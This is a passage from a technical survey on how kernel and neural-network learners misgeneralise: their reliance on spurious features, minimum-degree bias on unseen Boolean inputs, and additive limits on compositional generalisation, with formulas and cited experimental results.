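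For a = 0.8, C peaks at 0.20 when τ = 0.6 and then declines, because a large penalty shrinks the model's whole output and therefore the covariance. A heavily penalised model still uses the spurious feature, and the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps rising, from 0.17 at τ = 0.1 to 0.47 at τ = 0.5 and 0.75 at τ = 5.

### Simplicity as a property of the covariance

People often say that models prefer spurious features because they are simple. Bombari and Mondelli give this a meaning in terms of the covariance. One of their upper bounds on C is proportional to

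τ·[λ_max(Σ_zz) − λ_min(S)]/λ_min(S),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Σ_zz is the covariance of the spurious part, and S is the covariance that remains in the spurious part among examples with the same core part. When the object nearly determines the background, S has a small eigenvalue and the bound is large.

The largest eigenvalue of Σ_zz measures simplicity. The set-up fixes the total variance of the inputs, so a large top eigenvalue means that much of the variation lies along one direction, as it would if every background were either all blue or all green. In simulations with Gaussian data, C rose with this eigenvalue and fell as the smallest eigenvalue of S grew.

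In the two-variable case we can make the spurious feature stronger by multiplying it by s, as with the snow. The formula becomes

C = a²s²τ/((1 + τ)(s² + τ) − a²s²),

which gives these values of C for a = 0.8:

| τ | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

As τ approaches zero, every column goes to zero, so scale has no effect without the penalty. In the wolf example, a correlation of 0.8 means that the presence or absence of snow correctly indicates the animal in nine photographs out of ten. With that correlation and s = 3, the average model classifies a husky in snow correctly if τ is below about 0.52 and misclassifies it if τ is higher.

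### The trade-off with ordinary test loss

A developer could avoid this reliance by setting λ to zero, but some penalty usually lowers ordinary test loss. When labels are noisy, a small penalty reduces the variance of the predictions in proportion to τ, while the bias it adds grows only with τ², so the best penalty is above zero. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the λ with the lowest test loss lies in an interval where C is positive and increasing. Tuning λ on validation data from the training distribution therefore selects a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature, because the feature helps prediction within that distribution.

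To quantify this, we can replace the two variables with many independent pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair, which leaves the formula for C unchanged. Suppose there are four examples per pair, the target has variance 1 and the label noise has variance 0.25. The expected squared error on the noiseless target is 0.25 with no penalty and falls to a minimum of about 0.14 near τ = 0.2. At that point C is 0.16 and still rising towards its peak at τ = 0.6. C is still rising at the best τ only if the noise is not too strong for the amount of data. With a noise variance of 1, the best τ is about 0.66, just past the peak of C.

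Bombari and Mondelli checked the theory on MNIST images of zeros and ones, which they coloured red or blue so that colour correlated with the digit. As the theory predicted, C in linear regression on 1,000 and 2,000 images was near zero for small λ, rose as λ increased, and fell again for very large λ, where the test loss was high. Their CIFAR-10 experiments, which treated the foreground object as the core part and the background as the spurious part, also supported the analysis. Photographs are not Gaussian, and their labels are not a linear function of the pixels, so this agreement goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. However, the experiments used solvable models, so they provide little evidence about how a deep network would behave on the same images.

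The earlier paper *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) proved for random-feature and tangent-kernel regression that memorisation of spurious features weakens as generalisation improves. This result is compatible with this trade-off, which concerns the use of correlations shared by many examples. Unlike a memorised detail of one image, such a correlation helps to predict new labels from the same distribution.

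### Random features add a ridge of their own

The linear results extend to random-feature models. When inputs have many dimensions, each random feature σ(v·x) splits into a part that is linear in x and a remainder that is almost uncorrelated between different inputs. In the kernel matrix, the linear parts produce the usual similarities x·x′, while the remainders mostly add a constant to the diagonal. The ridge penalty λ also adds a constant there, so the model predicts almost as linear regression would with a larger λ. Earlier work had shown that the two models have matching training and test errors, and Bombari and Mondelli proved that their predictors also match, which they needed to extend C to random-feature models.

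This built-in ridge can be substantial. In the example with many pairs, a very wide ReLU random-feature model with no explicit penalty acts like linear regression with λ ≈ 0.18. This gives τ ≈ 0.27 and C ≈ 0.18, whereas unpenalised linear regression on the same data has an expected C of zero.

The total effective penalty also depends on the number of features. If the designer adds features without rescaling them, the kernel grows and an explicit λ matters less, but the built-in part of the penalty remains. Widening such a model therefore lowers its effective ridge towards a minimum. Where C rises with the effective ridge, the wider model relies less on the spurious feature.

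### Model size and minority groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, compared majority groups, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, with minority groups, where it disagrees. They found that larger models could do worse on the minority groups. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, hair colour was the label and gender the spurious feature, so blond men were a minority group. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land.

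They upweighted the minority groups during training, so that every group contributed equally to the loss, and recorded the error in the group where it was highest:

| Data and model | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, image network of varying width | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, varying number of random features | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
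| Synthetic data, varying number of random features | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average test error fell as the models grew in all three cases. The best small models did not fit all their training data, while the large ones had zero training error. Two of the three experiments used random-feature models, so feature learning cannot explain why these results differ from Bombari and Mondelli's.

One difference is the training objective. A small model cannot fit every example, so upweighting the minority groups makes mistakes on them count more in the loss and discourages reliance on the spurious feature. When a model is large enough to fit every example, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the classifier with the largest margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest training example. Group weights do not change which classifier this is, so upweighting did not help the large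 models. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed that without upweighting, models of every size had high worst-group error. Bombari and Mondelli studied ordinary squared error with no group weights, so increasing model size could not remove a benefit from upweighting.

The core feature is also much less reliable in Sagawa and colleagues' data. Each example in their synthetic set has 100 core inputs with noise variance 100 and 100 spurious inputs with noise variance 1. Averaging the core inputs gives the right label about 84% of the time. Averaging the spurious inputs recovers the spurious attribute almost perfectly, and that attribute matches the label in 90% of the training examples. Even an ideal classifier for the training distribution would therefore use the spurious inputs. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, by contrast, the spurious part adds no information about the label once the core part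 is fully known.

Noise in the core feature also makes a large model less likely to rely on it. A model that predicts from the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, whereas one that predicts from the core feature has to memorise every example on which noise makes that feature misleading, a constant share of the whole dataset. Memorising requires large weights, and training favours small ones. In a simplified linear model, Sagawa and colleagues showed that the squared norm of the weights grows with the number of minority examples in the first case and with the total number of examples in the second. They proved that the worst-group error can then be at least 2/3 in a large enough model but below 1/4 in a small one. The proof requires the majority to make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a far more extreme imbalance than the 90% in their simulations.

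Two controls support this explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in the synthetic data, or replaced the spurious signal with noise, larger models did better on the worst group too. Based on their analysis, they also tried discarding majority examples until all groups were equally large. On CelebA, a large model trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained with upweighting on the full dataset. The two models had nearly the same average error.

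Balancing group sizes does not remove every disparity between groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives the test error for each group in ridge regression on random projections of the inputs. It finds that a single model trained on both groups can amplify bias even when the groups are the same size.

### Gradient starvation

The explanations so far have rested on the final fit, but another is based on the course of training under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. One of its experiments used brightened dog pictures and darkened cat pictures for training and the original pictures for testing. Brightness slowed the learning of the other features.

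With logistic loss, an example with label y = ±1 and output f contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(yf)). This factor is 0.5 when the output is zero and about 0.007 when the output is correct with a margin of 5. Once the network has reached that margin on an example using a fast-learned feature, any slower feature in the example receives about 75 times less gradient than at the start. Squared error has no such effect in a linearised network, because the modes of the tangent kernel on the training set are learned independently.

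Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formalised this in the kernel regime in *Gradient Starvation*. They take the matrix of initial gradients on the training examples, multiply each row by its label, and decompose the result into singular vectors. Each singular vector is a feature, and its singular value is that feature's strength. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. Using a ridge penalty and an approximation to the training dynamics, they proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the examples couple them weakly.

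In a two-dimensional demonstration, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both inputs when no straight line could separate the classes. Shifting the points slightly made the classes separable along the horizontal axis with a margin of 0.1, and the network then used only the horizontal input. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical input again.

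Pezeshki and colleagues used the theory to derive a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises the squared outputs instead of the squared weights. In the linearised equations this cancels the coupling between examples. They tested it on coloured digits labelled by whether the digit was 5 or more, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% at test time. Standard training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale images. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

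The CelebA network was a standard 50-layer image classifier, so the remedy works far outside the setting of the theory. This is less direct evidence for the mechanism, because a penalty on confident outputs might help for other reasons. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the coloured-digit runs using the test environment, and used a modified penalty with four tuned settings on CelebA. But a further test fits their explanation. When they showed the networks colour without a digit, both the standard and the decoupled network relied on it, with 9.4% accuracy. The decoupled network was less confident in these answers, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

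### Availability and predictivity

In the coloured-digit experiment, colour was also the better predictor in training, because the flipped labels limited the digit's shape to 75% accuracy, below colour's accuracy in both parts of the training data. Some reliance on colour was therefore optimal for that distribution and needs no special explanation. Hermann and colleagues object that feature strength, as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, mixes predictivity, which is how often a feature indicates the right label, with availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

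Hermann and colleagues used synthetic data to vary predictivity and availability separately. Each of the 3,200 training examples has 100 inputs, which encode a core feature with 90% predictivity and a shortcut feature with equal or lower predictivity. Amplifying the shortcut makes it more available. Because the features correlate, even an optimal classifier partly relies on the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured shortcut bias as the trained model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, using a grid of 900 test points, including many where the features conflict.

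When a shortcut was amplified enough, networks preferred it to the core feature even though it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 85% predictivity and 64-fold amplification, nonlinear hidden units introduced more bias in deeper networks.

Hermann and colleagues also found the effect in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, and made the circle larger to increase its availability. An 18-layer image network relied too much on the circle, even when the circle was less predictive than the square. On Waterbirds, as the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Reducing the area of the background or removing its colour helped.

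One theoretical account uses the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, with a quadratic approximation to the kernel and classes of small variance. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut (s) than to the core feature (c) when a_s·μ_s is greater than a_c·μ_c, where a is a feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class mean from zero in units of the feature's standard deviation. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, their μ values are 1.04 and 1.28, so scaling up the shortcut by a factor of more than about 1.24 relative to the core feature should be enough to bias the network towards it. The result gives only the direction of the bias, because the difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, which doesn't show how large the difference will be in practice.

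Their theorem that linear networks are unbiased also needs careful interpretation. In the limit they study, the linear kernel has only one eigenmode, so rescaling a feature cannot change the shape of the prediction, and their measure of bias is zero for any choice of scales. Yet that eigenmode still weights each feature by the square of its scale, as the minimum-norm solution did in the wolf example. The low bias of the linear models they trained is better explained by the many exceptions in the data, which, like the added husky in snow, make scale irrelevant to an unpenalised linear fit.

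Bombari and Mondelli's equivalence suggests why a hidden layer would change this. Random nonlinear features act as a ridge penalty, which makes scale matter. The connection is only suggestive, because their theorem concerns a frozen hidden layer and inputs that vary in many directions, whereas Hermann and colleagues trained every layer and used inputs that varied in only two directions.

### Features that exist before training

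Each of these accounts uses features that are fixed before training. Calculating C requires specifying which part of the input is core and supplying the covariance of both parts. Pezeshki and colleagues take their features from the gradients of the untrained network. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) assumes that the core and spurious features are the dominant directions of the tangent-kernel matrix. A feature's simplicity then depends on eigenvalues or singular values that training cannot change. A network that learns its own features may change which of them are easy to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies spurious learning in trained ReLU networks.

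A fixed spectrum predicts part of what happens in such networks. In coloured-digit experiments, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* found that a network learned colour quickly and the digit's category became dominant only later, as we would expect if colour had the larger eigenvalue. But smaller training batches reduced the final reliance on colour, which the order of the eigenvalues does not explain, because it is the same for every batch size.

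## What kernel learners predict on kinds of input never seen in training

A kernel learner gives an answer even for inputs unlike any in its training data, as it did for the husky in snow, and we can calculate that answer. A similar calculation works for logical functions when training leaves out some combinations of inputs, and for inputs that combine familiar parts in new ways.

### The fit of lowest degree

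Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied functions of d inputs that each equal +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and the weights are unique. The majority vote of three voters, for example, is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so the last term has degree 3. The learner trains on every input outside some unseen set and fits them all exactly. This leaves no sampling error, so the learner's behaviour on the unseen set depends only on its inductive bias.

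Many functions fit the seen inputs. Abbe and colleagues rank them by the sum of their squared coefficients on products of the highest degree, then break ties at the next degree down, and so on. The function with the least weight on high degrees is the minimum-degree interpolator, and it is always unique. They proved that a random-feature model converges to it under a few conditions. The target and the unseen set may depend on only a fixed number P of the d inputs, which is the sparsity condition. The number of random features goes to infinity first, and then d does. The random weights have variance 1/d, and training ends at the minimum-norm solution. The nonlinearity must be able to express products of every degree up to P, which it can if its first P coefficients are nonzero in its expansion in Hermite polynomials, a standard basis for functions of a Gaussian variable.

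The result is another case of spectral bias. Over the full set of inputs, the eigenmodes of this kernel are the products themselves. The distribution of the random weights is symmetric across the d inputs, so products of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. There are roughly dᵏ/k! products of degree k, and their eigenvalues have a bounded sum, so each eigenvalue is at most of order 1/dᵏ. The condition on the nonlinearity keeps it from being much smaller. A coefficient c on a product of degree k therefore adds about c²dᵏ to the squared norm of the weights. For large d, any fixed amount of degree 3 adds more to the norm than any fixed amount of degree 2, so the minimum-norm fit uses as little of degree 3 as the data allow, even if that requires more of degree 2.

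### A frozen input and a missing vote

Suppose x₁ equals 1 throughout training and the target is x₁x₂. On the training data x₁x₂ and x₂ are the same function, just as snow and wolf were the same feature. The minimum-norm fit divides the output between them in proportion to their eigenvalues η₂ and η₁, so the product gets a share

ℓ = η₂/(η₁ + η₂).

Abbe and colleagues call the share ℓ "leakage". If η₂ is smaller than η₁ by a factor of d, ℓ is 1/(d + 1), or about 0.06 with 15 inputs. When x₁ = −1, the right answer is −x₂, but the model outputs (1 − 2ℓ)x₂, which has the wrong sign unless ℓ exceeds one half.

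A slightly more complex target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, again with x₁ fixed at 1. Each term loses its factor x₁, and in the limit the model learns x₂ + x₃x₄. (The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ also fits and has degree 2, but its first term has higher degree than x₂.) When x₁ = −1, the target is −(x₂ + x₃x₄), so the model's output has the right magnitude but the wrong sign, except on the half of these inputs where the two terms cancel and both functions are zero.

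In the majority example, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 during training. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0 on all the training data, which rearranges to x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Multiplying by x₃ gives a replacement of degree 2 for the term of degree 3, and the minimum-degree interpolator is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

On the unseen votes x₁ = x₂ = −1, this equals 2x₃ − 1. The output is +1 if voter 3 votes +1 and −3 if voter 3 votes −1, but the true majority is −1 in both cases. Voter 3 alone decides the sign of the output, even when the other two both disagree. The true majority function also fits the training data and is symmetric in the voters, but the kernel is not biased towards functions with that symmetry.

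The ReLU only partly meets the condition on the nonlinearity. Its Hermite coefficients vanish at odd degrees from 3 upwards, which makes a product of degree 3 about as hard for the model to fit as one of degree 4. Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU random-feature model on the target x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ fixed at 1. The model replaced the first term with x₁x₂, but it gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients. Those two cancel when x₀ = −1, so the model drops the second term there instead of reversing its sign as the target does.

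The same preference explains a common failure on inputs longer than those seen in training. The parity of k inputs is their product, and the number of −1s can stand for an input's length. If training includes only inputs with at most r of them, some function of degree r or less fits perfectly. For three inputs and r = 1, that function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, which outputs −3 instead of +1 when two inputs are −1. Abbe and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of such a fit is larger than the square of the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. For k = 15 and r = 10 this is over a million, while a model that always answered zero would have an error of 1. They also trained an ordinary fully connected network on the 15-input parity, and found that the shorter the training inputs were, the less weight the network put on the full product and the more it put on low-degree terms.

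### What transformers do on the same tasks

No comparable theorem covers transformers, so the evidence for them is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained an encoder-only transformer, in which every position can attend to every other, on three target functions of 15 inputs each. One target was x₁x₂, with the case where both are −1 left out of training, for which the minimum-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1. On all three, the transformer's coefficients, averaged over ten runs, were very close to those of the minimum-degree interpolator, as were the random-feature model's.

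They also added 37 irrelevant inputs to the three votes. On the unseen combinations of votes, the random-feature model predicted that the outcome would match voter 3's vote, and the transformer did nearly the same, with a little leakage. Leakage was considerably greater in a fully connected network with four hidden layers and in a two-layer network with mean-field scaling, which lets features change during training. No model recovered the symmetric majority function.

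Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated these tasks and measured accuracy. An exact minimum-degree fit gets every unseen parity input wrong and half of the unseen majority inputs right. Their default transformers scored 100% on the seen inputs of both tasks. On unseen inputs, they scored 0% for parity and about 60% for majority, with majority scores varying widely between runs. Adding an attention mask that encoded which inputs belong together raised accuracy on unseen inputs to 100% for both tasks. A mask with as many parameters but no such information left the parity score at 0%. The network could therefore represent the right function all along, but training selected another. The mask is limited as a remedy because the designer has to know the structure of the task in advance.

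Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards functions whose output seldom changes when one input is flipped, and finds that this bias persists after training. Parity is the opposite extreme, because flipping any input changes its output. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves that sparse, low-degree functions generalise well, though the proof assumes an idealised learner biased towards flat regions of the loss.

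### Where the preference for low degree weakens

The theorem requires many irrelevant inputs, and the preference for the minimum-degree fit can disappear without them. When the target was the parity of four inputs and there were no others, Abbe and colleagues' transformer almost recovered the true function even though one input never varied in training. Adding a few irrelevant inputs restored the minimum-degree fit. Large learning rates can also increase leakage in the fully connected and mean-field networks.

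The type of attention also matters. Most language models use causal attention, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tested causal attention with 16 inputs and a target that was the product of two of them, one frozen, in eight different placements. Without position embeddings, the vectors that encode where each input is, leakage was 0.55 in one placement, 0.47 in another, and at most 0.15 in the other six. When leakage is near one half, the two candidate functions cancel on the new inputs, so the model's output there is close to zero. With position embeddings, leakage was at most 0.17 in all eight placements. The close agreement with theory therefore comes from an architecture that differs from the usual language model in a way that affects the results.

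Training the hidden layers does not by itself remove the preference. Abbe and colleagues proved that, as the initial weights of a linear network are made smaller and approach zero, the trained network comes to ignore a frozen input and represents its effect as a constant. Their proof covers networks that give each input its own chain of weights, and two-layer fully connected networks whose initial weights meet a certain condition.

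Changing the training objective can help. One of the 15-input targets was a sum of products of three neighbouring inputs, with the inputs arranged in a ring. The minimum-degree fit to it has a mean squared error of 8 over all inputs, and the transformer's was 8.14. Abbe and colleagues then penalised the network for changing its output when the inputs were reordered. The network largely recovered the missing product, and its error fell to 0.95. Like the attention mask, this penalty uses knowledge of the task that the designer has but that is not in the training data.

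### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, showed that the result can fail once inputs take more than two values. Their simplest counterexample has the constant target 1, with x₁ again fixed at 1 in training and at least three possible values for every other input. The minimum-degree fit is the constant itself. But a random-feature model with the nonlinearity σ(z) = (1 + z)² converges to

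f(x) = (2/5)x₁ + 3/5.

At x₁ = −1 the output is 0.2 instead of 1, and at x₁ = −2 it is −0.2. A simulation with 15 inputs and 1,024 features gave coefficients of 0.37 and 0.62, so the effect does not depend on an extreme limit.

These fifths come from the different ways the model can output a constant. All the random features share an average level, and with ±1 inputs, raising that level requires a far smaller weight norm than the other ways. Raising it also adds a small multiple of every squared input, which is harmless when the inputs are ±1 because their squares always equal 1. When inputs take three or more values, the squares vary and the model has to cancel each one separately. This adds so much to the norm that the shared level contributes only a fifth of the output. The bias term and x₁ are interchangeable while x₁ = 1, and each contributes two fifths.

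Pushkin and colleagues also found settings where the low-degree preference survives. With a sigmoid nonlinearity, the coefficient of x₁ was only 0.007 on the same task. For real inputs and suitable polynomial nonlinearities, they proved that the model still reaches the lowest possible degree if the random weights shrink towards zero while the number of inputs stays fixed. A version of the Boolean theorem also holds when the inputs are complex roots of unity, of which +1 and −1 are the simplest example.

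Their transformer results were mixed. Given the constant target, the transformer learned the constant and ignored x₁. They then trained it on x₁x₂ with inputs from {−1, 0, 1} and at least one of the two factors always equal to 1. The minimum-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1, but at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ the network settled within about 0.02 of these coefficients:

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

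This polynomial has degree 4, but on these inputs it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The transformer therefore seems to have learned a rule that is simple by some measure other than polynomial degree. A run at a tenth of that learning rate had not converged after six million steps, but it was also moving towards something other than the linear fit. Low degree is thus a good description of the functions both learners tend to learn on ±1 inputs, but either may learn higher-degree functions on other inputs.

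### New combinations of familiar parts

Many unseen inputs are new combinations of familiar parts, such as a pink elephant for someone who has seen pink things and elephants. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what kernel learners can do with such inputs. They assume that each input has several parts and that the kernel depends only on how many parts two inputs share. The kernel has this property when inputs are encoded as indicator variables, one for each possible value of each part, and keeps it when an infinitely wide random network is applied to that encoding.

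For inputs with two parts, let κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ be the similarity of inputs that share none, one or both. Then

K = κ₀ + (κ₁ − κ₀)·[same first part] + (κ₁ − κ₀)·[same second part] + (κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀)·[both the same],

where a bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The learner's prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, and for a new combination the last bracket is zero every time, because no training example shares both parts with it. What remains is one value for the first part plus one value for the second:

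f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

When inputs have more parts, the learner adds up a value for each part and for each combination of parts that it saw in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. It restricts the learner's predictions only on new inputs. If the coefficient of the last bracket is positive, the learner can fit any labels on the training set, so a perfect training score doesn't show whether it can solve the task on new inputs.

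Kernels of this type cannot solve some tasks that look simple. In transitive equivalence, the learner sees pairs of items and has to say whether they belong to the same class, and it should infer from A = B and B = C that A = C. If A and C are in one class, D and F are in the other, and the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are left out of training, a correct learner needs positive outputs for AC and DF and negative outputs for AF and DC. But the kernel's outputs for AC and DF add up to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and so do its outputs for AF and DC. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so the kernel cannot get all four pairs right. Changing the depth, nonlinearity or training set size does not remove this contradiction, although Lippl and Stachenfeld found that networks that learn their features can solve the task.

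A kernel learner can generalise a transitive ordering, inferring A > C from A > B and B > C, because it can give each item a rank and output the difference between the two ranks. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, added a single exception to such an ordering, a low item that beats a higher one. The kernel can memorise the exception through its combination term, but the exception also disturbs the ranks, typically reversing their order across the items between those two items. Whether comparisons in that range are still correct depends on the kernel and the strength of the ridge penalty. For linear networks, *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) predicts which additive laws the training facts determine and when each emerges during training, but leaves non-additive relations as an open question.

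### The memorisation leak

A kernel learner can also misgeneralise on tasks it is capable of solving. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition task, each input is a pair of items, each item stands for a hidden number, and the label is the sum of the two numbers. The training set includes every pair with at least one item from a small set of p partner items, whose numbers average zero. The test pairs contain no partner items.

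The relevant property of the kernel is

S = (κ₁ − κ₀)/(κ₂ − κ₀),

the share of the representation devoted to each single part. The combination gets the remaining share, 1 − 2S. Take an item worth v and write u for the value that the learner assigns to it as a single part. In training, the item appears with p partners. Each time, the combination term has to supply what the single parts leave over, which on average is v − u. The part of the squared norm that depends on u is then smallest when

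u/S = p(v − u)/(1 − 2S), so u = mv with m = pS/(1 + (p − 2)S).

The combination term contributes nothing on new combinations, so the learner predicts m times the true sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorisation leak. With S = 0.4 and a single partner item, m is 0.67 and the learner predicts 4.67 for 3 + 4. With three partner items, m is 0.86 and the prediction is 6.

| S | m for p = 1 | m for p = 2 | m for p = 3 |
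|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Training error is zero in every cell. Only a kernel without a combination term (S = 0.5) avoids the leak, and that kernel could not fit an exception. More partner items help because a single value u works for all of them, while each combination needs its own memorised correction. The formula does not depend on the size of the partner numbers, so extrapolating beyond them should be no harder than interpolating between them. Greater depth makes the problem worse. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that the combination's share tends to 1 in very deep random ReLU networks, which turns the learner into a lookup table.

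### A context that predicts two thirds of the answers

Their third task has three parts, namely a context and two features. In context 1 the answer is the category of feature 1, and in context 2 it is the category of feature 2. A kernel learner can represent this rule as a sum of values for context-feature pairs, all of which occur in training. In the hardest version, training leaves out every input in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1:

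| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Category 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Category 1 | Category 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Category 2 | Category 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Category 2 | Category 1 | 2 | 1 | no |

A learner that ignored both features and answered with the context's number would be right on four of the six training inputs and wrong on both inputs in the last row. A kernel learner can take this shortcut and memorise the remaining third of the training data with its combination term. Lippl and Stachenfeld computed the predictions for a wide range of kernels, and each kernel was either 100% or 0% accurate on the new inputs. In the hardest version, the only kernels that succeeded were those that represented pairs of parts strongly compared with single parts, so the result depended on the depth and nonlinearity of the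 random network. When training omitted only four of the 36 feature combinations, the context predicted 9/16 of the training answers, and most kernels generalised correctly.

A smaller case has an exact formula. A kernel learner is trained on a wolf in snow, a husky in snow and a wolf on grass, then tested on a husky on grass. Grass appears only with wolves in training, and the shortcut "grass means wolf, snow means husky" is right for two of the three training pictures. Let S be the similarity between two pictures that share only the animal or only the background, where identical pictures have similarity 1 and pictures that share neither have similarity 0. The output for the test picture is then 2S²/(1 − 2S²) times its correct value. For S = 0.4 this is 0.47, so the learner still classifies the picture correctly, but the shortcut has reduced the margin by more than half.

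### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld checked these predictions on trained networks by replacing each abstract part with a randomly chosen image from some category. They used pairs or triples of MNIST digits for convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 photographs for vision transformers and residual networks (ResNets, whose layers each add a correction to their input). They trained all the weights by ordinary backpropagation.

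On new combinations, the networks' average outputs closely fit a sum of values for familiar parts and pairs. This supports the theory less than it may seem to, because the test tasks are themselves additive, so a network that solved them perfectly would also fit such a sum. The errors are more informative because the theory makes specific predictions about them.

On the addition task, the networks' answers were compressed towards zero and roughly proportional to the true sum, as expected from the leak, although the relation was noisier for ResNets and vision transformers. The compression was weaker when training included more partner items or when the two images were further apart. In the convolutional networks, where units respond to small neighbourhoods, greater distance raised S in an intermediate layer. The effect of distance was slight in vision transformers. Adding fully connected layers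 to the convolutional network made generalisation worse, as predicted.

Results on the context task also matched the theory's predictions. All three architectures scored better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest one. A network that had learned nothing useful about the new inputs would be right about half the time, so a score below chance is hard to explain as confusion alone. For the convolutional networks, the researchers inferred large weights for the context on its own, which is consistent with the shortcut. However, when the digits were close together, accuracy on the hardest version rose from below chance to about one half.

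Other results did not fit the formula. With four partner items, convolutional networks compressed their answers more when extrapolating than when interpolating, a difference the formula rules out. Fully connected ReLU networks trained on the abstract parts departed further from the formula. When the partner numbers were −4 and 4, so that every test number lay between them, these networks added perfectly, although the formula gives m = 2S for p = 2, which should have left visible compression. ResNets and vision transformers did not fit their training data perfectly, so part of their error may have another source.

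The assumption that the kernel depends only on how many parts two inputs share can also fail. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained readouts on the representations of 1,800 published models that had learned to represent simple shapes, where similarity depended on more than the number of shared parts. On average over many versions of each task, the readouts were still close to additive and could not solve transitive equivalence. But because the assumption failed, a higher S no longer went with a lower error on addition.

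Lippl and Stachenfeld give no quantitative bounds for deep networks. They measured S in the tangent kernel of their convolutional networks before training and compared it with the compression after training. Networks with a higher S compressed less, but not by the amounts the formula gives. S had changed substantially by the end of training, so these networks were outside the kernel regime, where the formula need not hold.

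## Theory of misgeneralisation in networks that learn their features

A theory of networks that leave the kernel regime has to describe how their features change during training. So far theorists can do this mostly for two-layer networks and artificial data, but the results cover two kinds of misgeneralisation.

### Two relevant inputs among many

The standard test case is XOR. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two inputs differ. The other d − 2 inputs are noise. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn this function from about d examples, up to powers of log d. The proof covers ordinary minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates all the weights using one small batch of examples at a time. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification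 with Zero-Margin* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to Gaussian inputs.

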